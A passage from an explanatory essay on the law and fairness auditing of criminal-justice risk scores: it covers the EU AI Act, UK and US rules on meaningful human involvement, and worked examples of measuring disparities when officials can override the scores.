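The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates the tools as well as the decisions. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

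That exception suits a detective trying to establish who committed a crime better than a parole board trying to predict whether a prisoner will commit another. A reoffending score is therefore lawful only if it doesn't rest "solely" on profiling. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes some law enforcement tools that assess the risk of reoffending, so legislators evidently expected some of these tools to remain legal.

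It is less clear what else has to go into them. One could call a PSA score a profile, but one could also call the convictions behind it objective facts. The Act might not cover the PSA at all, because a table of points that a clerk can add up by hand may not count as an "AI system".

Advisory risk scores generally don't qualify for the exemption in Article 6. It frees a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk duties if the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". But the exemption covers only limited jobs, such as preparing a file or polishing work that a person has already finished, and it never applies to a system that profiles people, as risk scores generally do. A company therefore couldn't avoid the duties by pointing out that a board like Alabama's ignores its tool.

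The provider makes the initial assessment before the system goes on the market. Nobody has used it yet, so the provider's evidence is mostly about what the system is for.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

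The provision is more specific than Wisconsin's list of warnings because it covers the design of the tool and the powers of the staff. But a police force whose officers accepted every rating could still comply. The provision doesn't require anyone to test staff with recommendations known to be wrong.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as policing, migration and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

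### Human involvement in UK and US state law

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these rules, in force since February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful with safeguards, including a right to human intervention, though stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. The Act sets a matching test for the police and other law enforcement bodies.

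The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind UK courts because it came after Brexit. A British credit bureau could still argue that only the lender's staff make the decision. But the instruction to consider profiling gives a judge grounds to disregard the involvement of an employee who merely confirms a score.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement in more detail. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on this technology. The regulations don't apply to courts or parole boards.

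The state's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover any automated system that makes or "facilitates" a decision about a job. They therefore don't have to define human involvement, and an employer can't escape them by having a manager review the score.

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a law covering AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision. That included AI that assisted with the decision and could alter the outcome, so a tool could qualify even if staff usually ignored it. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, so the original wording is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to how courts treat advisory scores.

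Since July 1, 2025, a Virginia law specific to criminal justice has required a judge or other responsible official to make every decision on bail, sentencing, probation and parole. No such decision may be made without a human decision-maker's involvement, but the statute doesn't require that involvement to be meaningful. A judge who accepted every recommendation from an AI tool after a glance would seem to comply. Defendants can raise any objection the law allows to such a tool's recommendation or prediction.

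### The evidence each test needs

These tests call for very different evidence, and some don't depend on how people use the score at all.

| Rule | What matters | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, *Loomis* | Whether the score determined the sentence | The judge's stated reasons, and sentences in similar cases without a score |
| Canada, *Ewert* | Whether the prison service used a tool without checking it | Policies, prisoners' files and validation studies |
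| EU, SCHUFA | Whether others draw strongly on the score | Refusal rates at low and high scores, for each group |
| EU, AI Act exemption | Whether the system profiles people | The tool's design and intended purpose |
| EU, AI Act oversight duty | Whether staff can understand and override the output | Design documents, training records and staff powers |
| UK | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Time spent on cases, information reviewed and overrides |
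| California privacy rules | Whether a person understood, analysed and could change the result | Training, case notes and authority to decide |
| Virginia | Whether a human decision-maker was involved | A record of who decided |

Override rates will probably be the most common evidence under the UK and SCHUFA tests, because agencies can easily count overrides. But a low or high rate doesn't establish how carefully staff check the scores. Rates broken down by score, group and direction of override are much harder to misread.

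It would be better still to have decision-makers record what they intend to do before they see the score. If a judge writes down "probation", sees a high score and then chooses prison, the file contains direct evidence that the score mattered in that case. Loomis had no such evidence. The method is imperfect because people who have committed to a decision may be reluctant to change it, as Douglas County's caseworkers perhaps were, and officials in a hurry might fill in the first answer carelessly. But it would take little effort, and it would give defendants evidence about their own cases, which group statistics can't provide.

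Who has to produce the evidence may matter as much as what it contains. In Wisconsin the burden fell on Loomis, who had one transcript and no access to other defendants' cases. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and Mike also puts the burden of proving real human involvement on the organisation. This is more practical, because the organisation has the records or could have kept them.

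## Measuring fairness when people can override the score

Most fairness checks on a risk tool compare its scores with what people later did. An auditor looks up who was arrested again, then tests whether the tool is calibrated or has the same false positive rate in every group. When officials can override the score, the auditor also has to examine their decisions, because a fair score doesn't guarantee fair decisions.

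### What an audit of the score can find

Auditing a score can reveal wrong inputs, badly chosen weights, and groups whose members reoffend at different rates despite having the same score. It can sometimes also suggest where a disparity begins. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) compares two tools that ranked people for housing services in Allegheny County. Under the older tool, Black and white clients received services at similar rates, but whatever the threshold, a larger share of white clients scored above it. Higher scores meant greater need and higher priority for help, so the scoring itself was a possible source of disparity. The newer tool gave the two groups more similar scores.

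Recent audits go beyond error rates. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reanalysed ProPublica's COMPAS data with causal methods to separate bias already in the data from bias that a model adds. They conclude that regression models like COMPAS make the racial bias in the data worse. They also argue that correcting it need not reduce useful accuracy, because arrests are a distorted measure of crime and a model can predict arrests well but crime badly. COMPAS had already scored the people in these data, so the results are probably better evidence of how such models behave in general than of how Northpointe built COMPAS.

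*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tests whether a risk score fully accounts for racial differences in how soon people reoffend. Within each score group, it plots the share of people of each race who have reoffended over time. If the curves differ, something besides the score must contribute to the disparity. The curves did not clearly differ over a short follow-up, but the paper ultimately rejects the idea that the score alone explains the disparity. The test can't identify what else contributes.

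None of these audits can establish whether an official would have decided differently without the score.

### An 18-point gap

Suppose a tool recommends release for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The parole board follows half of the release recommendations for A but only 30% of those for B, and it releases nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
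| Release recommendations that the board follows | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Released | 30% | 12% | 18 points |

An auditor who looked only at the tool would report a gap of 20 points, slightly more than the gap in releases. In relative terms, though, the board made the disparity much worse. Members of A were 1.5 times as likely as members of B to get a favourable recommendation, but 2.5 times as likely to be released.

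One can split the 18 points between the tool and the board by multiplying each gap by the average of the other rate:

$$\underbrace{(0.60-0.40)\times 0.40}_{\text{unequal recommendations}}+\underbrace{(0.50-0.30)\times 0.50}_{\text{unequal adherence}}=0.08+0.10=0.18$$

Unequal recommendations account for 8 points and unequal adherence for 10. This split depends on the convention of using averages. With A's adherence rate instead of the average, recommendations would account for 10 points and adherence for 8. With B's rate, they would account for 6 and 12.

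Whichever convention the auditor picks, the split describes the gap but doesn't show what caused it. The board reads the same criminal records the tool uses, so it might have released many of the same people without the tool. The split also doesn't predict what a reform would achieve. If the tool's designers equalised the recommendation rate at 50% for each group, the board might reject more of the new recommendations for group B, and the gap would then fall by less than 8 points.

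To learn how the score affected the gap, the auditor needs to know what the board would have done without it. Suppose the board would have released 28% of A and 14% of B. The gap would have been 14 points, so the score widened it by 4. If the groups are the same size, the board releases 21% of all applicants with or without the score, and a study of the overall release rate would find no effect. If the board would instead have released 32% of A and 10% of B, the score narrowed the gap by 4 points, even though the 18-point gap with the score still splits into 8 and 10.

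A second board uses the same tool but releases 20% of each group whatever the score. An audit of the tool would again find a 20-point gap in recommendations, but here the unfair score produces no gap in releases.

Release rates are still a crude measure of fairness. Group A might be less likely to reoffend, which could justify some of the first board's gap. The second board might choose its 20% carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

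### Comparing people who would respond alike

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, proposed a definition that addresses both problems. Under principal fairness, people whom a decision would affect in the same way should have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. For bail, they sort defendants into four types by whether they would commit a new crime if the judge detained them and if she released them. In symbols,

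$$\Pr(D \mid R, A)=\Pr(D \mid R)$$

where $D$ is the decision, $R$ the person's type and $A$ the group. The table gives their numerical example.

| Type | New crime if detained? | New crime if released? | Detained in group A | Detained in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Preventable | No | Yes | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
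| Backlash | Yes | No | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Everyone | | | 250 of 500 (50%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |

These decisions satisfy principal fairness because the two groups' detention rates match in every row except the total. The judge detains more of group A because it has more people of the "dangerous" type. The decisions would still fail more familiar tests. For example, among people who committed a new crime, she had detained 60% of A and 50% of B.

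The harsher decision in Dane County was cash bail. Many people can pay it and be released, so they can still commit a new crime. According to Imai and colleagues' figures, 110 of the 481 people with cash bail had a new arrest.

The definition can also reveal unfairness when release rates are equal. Suppose the board that releases 20% of each group has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and in each group 50 are safe and 50 are preventable. It releases 20 safe people from A, but 10 safe and 10 preventable people from B. A safe applicant then has a 40% chance of release in A and a 20% chance in B.

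Principal fairness depends on which outcome the auditor chooses, so the same decisions can be fair when the outcome is new crimes and unfair when it is missed court dates. It compares groups and does not guarantee that any individual is treated fairly. It also takes people's types as given, although Imai and Jiang point out that past discrimination can affect people's circumstances and therefore how likely they are to offend. A critic could reasonably object to calling a decision fair when it passes on the effects of that discrimination.

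Nobody can observe a person's type. A released man who commits a crime may be preventable or dangerous, and the record doesn't show which. Imai and Jiang therefore assume that detention never causes anyone to commit a crime, which rules out the backlash type, and that the auditor's data include everything relevant that the judge used.

Suppose the auditor then estimates that 50% of a group would commit a new crime if released and 20% would do so even if detained. The group must be 20% dangerous, 30% preventable and 50% safe. If 40 of every 100 members were released and committed no crime, all 40 were safe, so the judge must have detained the other 10 safe people, which is 20% of the safe people in the group. The auditor repeats this for the other group and compares the two rates.

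The assumption about data is hard to believe when lawyers and police tell the judge things that aren't in any database. Imai and colleagues, who applied principal fairness to the Dane County trial, therefore also tested how far their results depend on it. Their early data suggest that the printout widened an existing gap between men and women and had little effect on racial gaps. In the raw counts, 20.9% of women got cash bail without the printout and 16.2% with it, compared with 26.4% and 28.2% of men. The gap was 5.5 points without the printout and 12 points with it, but the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so the widening could easily be due to chance.

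In their later method, Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid these assumptions by considering only how a person would behave if released. As a result, they can't distinguish preventable people from dangerous ones.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) also compare defendants by how they would behave if released, but their audit doesn't need a risk score. Like Angelova and colleagues, they rely on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, here in New York City. Because no judge there releases nearly everyone, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extend the trend among judges with high release rates to estimate what the misconduct rate for each race would be if everyone were released.

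A hypothetical judge releases 75 of 100 white defendants, and 10 of those released miss court or are arrested again. She also releases 68 of 100 Black defendants, of whom 14 miss court or are arrested again. Based on the lenient judges' cases, an estimated 20 of the 100 white defendants and 30 of the 100 Black defendants would have had one of these outcomes if all had been released.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
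|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble | 65 of 80 (81%) | 54 of 70 (77%) | 4 points |
| Would miss court or have a new arrest | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 3 points |
| All defendants | 75 of 100 (75%) | 68 of 100 (68%) | 7 points |

So roughly half of her 7-point gap remains among people who would behave alike. In the real data, white defendants' release rate was 6.8 points higher, and 4.2 of those points remained after this correction. Also adjusting for criminal history and type of crime would have removed another 0.7 points. Arnold and colleagues don't assume that those 0.7 points are free of discrimination, because a judge can discriminate by giving a record more weight than it deserves. The same caution applies to Goh and colleagues' later New York figures, in which similar adjustments nearly halved the racial gap in release.

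The result depends on the extended trend, though it held up when Arnold and colleagues extended the trend in different ways. The result covers the whole decision, so it can't isolate a risk score's contribution.

### When a fairer score leads to less fair decisions

Designers often leave race and sex out of a tool so that people with the same record get the same score. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows how this can backfire when the person using the tool already believes two groups differ more than they do.

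Take people with similar records, of whom 25% in group A and 35% in group B reoffend. An official believes that the difference is 20 points rather than 10. A tool that ignores group membership predicts 30% for everyone. She accepts 30% as the average but learns nothing about the difference, so she puts A at 20% and B at 40%. Had the tool given her separate predictions of 25% and 35%, she would have had a reason to correct her belief. In the model, her new estimate of the gap is a weighted average of what she believed, $\delta$, and the true difference, $\Delta$:

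$$\text{gap}=(1-w)\,\delta+w\,\Delta,\qquad w=\frac{\frac{n}{2}\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\frac{n}{2}\tau^2}$$

The weight $w$ grows with the number of past cases behind the prediction, $n$, and with her doubt about her own beliefs, $\tau^2$. It shrinks with the noise in individual outcomes, $\sigma^2$. If $w$ is 0.8, her gap falls from 20 points to 12.

| Gap in predicted risk | Tool ignores group | Tool gives separate predictions |
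|---|---|---|
| The tool's prediction is final | 0 points | 10 points |
| The official has the last word | 20 points | 12 points |

An auditor who examined only the tool would prefer the version that ignores group membership, but that version leads to the larger gap once the official is involved. With enough data, it also makes her predictions less accurate, so the larger gap isn't offset by better accuracy. Gillis and colleagues expect the same result from leaving out facts closely associated with the group.

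The reversal occurs only if the official exaggerates the difference. If she believed it was only 5 points, separate predictions would raise her gap to 9. She must also be willing to learn, and someone who just dislikes group B may not be. The model also assumes that the tool's data measure behaviour accurately. If police arrest members of B more readily, separate predictions could lead her to mistake a difference in policing for a difference in behaviour. This problem is so common in criminal justice that the model is not a good argument for putting race into risk scores, which the law may forbid anyway.

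Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 online participants to guess how well people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with the average score of similar people. Some saw averages that combined men and women, while others saw a separate average for each sex. Participants who saw combined averages rated men above women, although women had done better. The difference disappeared among participants who saw separate averages.

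This fits the model less well than it first appears. When the men and women had the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw combined averages rated the two sexes about equally. They instead misjudged how education relates to maths scores for each sex, a kind of mistake the model doesn't include. The 2023 version of the paper labels these results preliminary.

### Unequal responses to the same score

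Even an official with no false beliefs about groups may react more strongly to a high score for some people than for others. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested for this with 554 online participants in June 2018. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a prediction from a calibrated tool about as accurate as those used in American courts.

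Because both sets of participants judged the same defendants, Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved people:

$$I=\frac{t-c}{r-c}$$

Here $c$ is the average estimate without the score, $t$ is the average estimate with it, and $r$ is the score. If the average estimate is 30% without the score and 36% with it, and the score is 40%, then $I$ is 0.6.

When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, it influenced people about equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, $I$ was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. At those rates, a score 10 points above the unaided estimate would raise a Black defendant's estimated risk by 6.8 points and a white defendant's by 5.4. This is a small difference in one person's estimated risk, but it could decide the outcome for someone near a cut-off.

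Participants also went above the score in 30% of their estimates for Black defendants and 22% of those for white defendants. Race itself did not significantly predict these departures. Participants were reacting to earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the score had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants. New York's bail judges may also be making the mistake of counting these records twice.

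The score still cut participants' false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, and Black and white defendants got a similar share of the possible improvement. The score alone had a false positive rate of 10.1%, so participants lost much of the available benefit by departing from it. Someone who cares mainly about needless detention could accept the unequal responses because the score reduced mistakes for both groups.

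*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen) describes a larger experiment from March 2019, which tested five ways of presenting the score to participants in a bail task. Under all five, high scores influenced participants more for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the difference was statistically significant under three. When participants saw the score beside the profile, $I$ was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Telling participants after each guess what the defendant had actually done made their departures from the score more unequal and their guesses less accurate.

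In the most promising arrangement, participants made their own estimate, then saw the score and revised the estimate. The difference in $I$ fell from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of that fall may come from the measurement, because Green and Chen compared these participants with their own first guesses, which leaves out any bias already in those guesses. But the racial difference in departures from the score, which doesn't have this problem, also fell by about three-quarters.

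Another arrangement listed the facts that had raised or lowered each score. This might have stopped people from counting those facts twice, but it did not remove the disparity. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) discusses the use of explanations in parole decisions.

Scores can also change how people turn a prediction into a decision. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on Green and Chen's joint work, reports that participants became more risk-averse when they saw a risk score. As a result, two people could agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of misconduct, but only the one who saw the score would detain him.

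These participants were members of the public who had no responsibility for anyone's freedom, so the effects may differ in size among officials. The field evidence is mixed. Kentucky's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found no racial difference in how readily Allegheny's child welfare staff followed mandatory flags. In the Colorado trial, a score seems to have reduced needless investigations of Black families. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score led staff to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype.

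### Whether to audit the score at all

One view is that auditors should concentrate on decisions, because only decisions harm people. A biased score doesn't keep anyone in prison if the parole board ignores it. Green and Chen therefore call the fairness of the tool an indirect concern. Auditing the tool can do harm if officials cite a good result as proof that the whole process is fair. Green (2020) argues more broadly in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that a focus on algorithmic fairness narrows what people consider when they judge whether a system is just, and that "fair" algorithms can reinforce discrimination.

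The opposing view begins with how much officials vary. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found that each magistrate ruled the same way in similar cases about 76% of the time on average, far more often than different magistrates agreed with each other. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The study didn't examine risk scores, but it suggests that a score that counts youth against people could do great harm in one courtroom and none in another. An average over all decisions would hide this difference, and many officials decide too few cases for an auditor to assess each official separately.

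The way officials use scores also changes over time. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia came to rely less on their tools within a few years, so an audit of early decisions would soon have been out of date. In Louisiana, by contrast, the 2024 law made TIGER's ratings binding. An audit of only the board's past decisions would have revealed little about the new law's likely effects.

Finally, decisions are harder to audit and correct than scores. Outcomes take years to collect, and auditors have to rely on assumptions because of the selective labels problem. A developer can test a score on old records before anyone uses it, and changing a tool's weights is easier than changing the habits of dozens of judges. Still, in a simulation by Arnold and colleagues, race-specific release quotas for the most discriminatory judges cut average discrimination by 36%, although such quotas would probably face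 legal challenges.

Scores are still worth auditing, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of how fair the decisions are. The result shows what could happen if officials relied on the score. It isn't a worst case, because officials who follow the score selectively can make the outcome more unequal than the score, as happened in relative terms with the first board. It would be sensible to audit the score before officials start using it and again whenever the tool or its legal force changes, and to audit decisions regularly for as long as officials see the score.

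### The data an auditor needs

To repeat the calculation for the first board with real cases, an auditor needs each person's group and five other things:

- **The score shown.** This means the number or label on the official's screen, with the date. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study Allegheny's software fault only because they had both the displayed scores and the correct ones.
- **The recommendation.** The file should identify the version of the rule that produced it. In Alabama, the same applicant could get a different recommendation under the 2020 and 2025 worksheets.
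- **The decision.** The record should name the person who made it, so that auditors can look for differences between officials. For bail, it should also show whether the defendant actually got out.
- **The reason for any override.** Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of rulings that no simple rule could explain. Every one involved a data error, charges from outside the county, or details from the hearing that the database lacked. Auditors should also ask for reasons in a sample of cases where the official agreed, since careless agreement leaves no trace.
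- **A comparison without the score.** The best source is a randomised trial like Dane County's. Where a court won't allow that, officials can record a provisional decision before they see the score, which in Green and Chen's experiment also made responses less unequal.

The comparison without the score is the hardest to get, partly because it takes so many cases. A trial would need about 12,500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point widening in the worked example, with the cases divided evenly between the two groups and between hearings with and without the score. New York's parole board sees that many people in about 15 months, but Alabama's would need nearly five years at its fiscal 2025 rate. Smaller boards could pool their data with others that use the same tool, though a pooled estimate might hide opposite responses to it at different boards.
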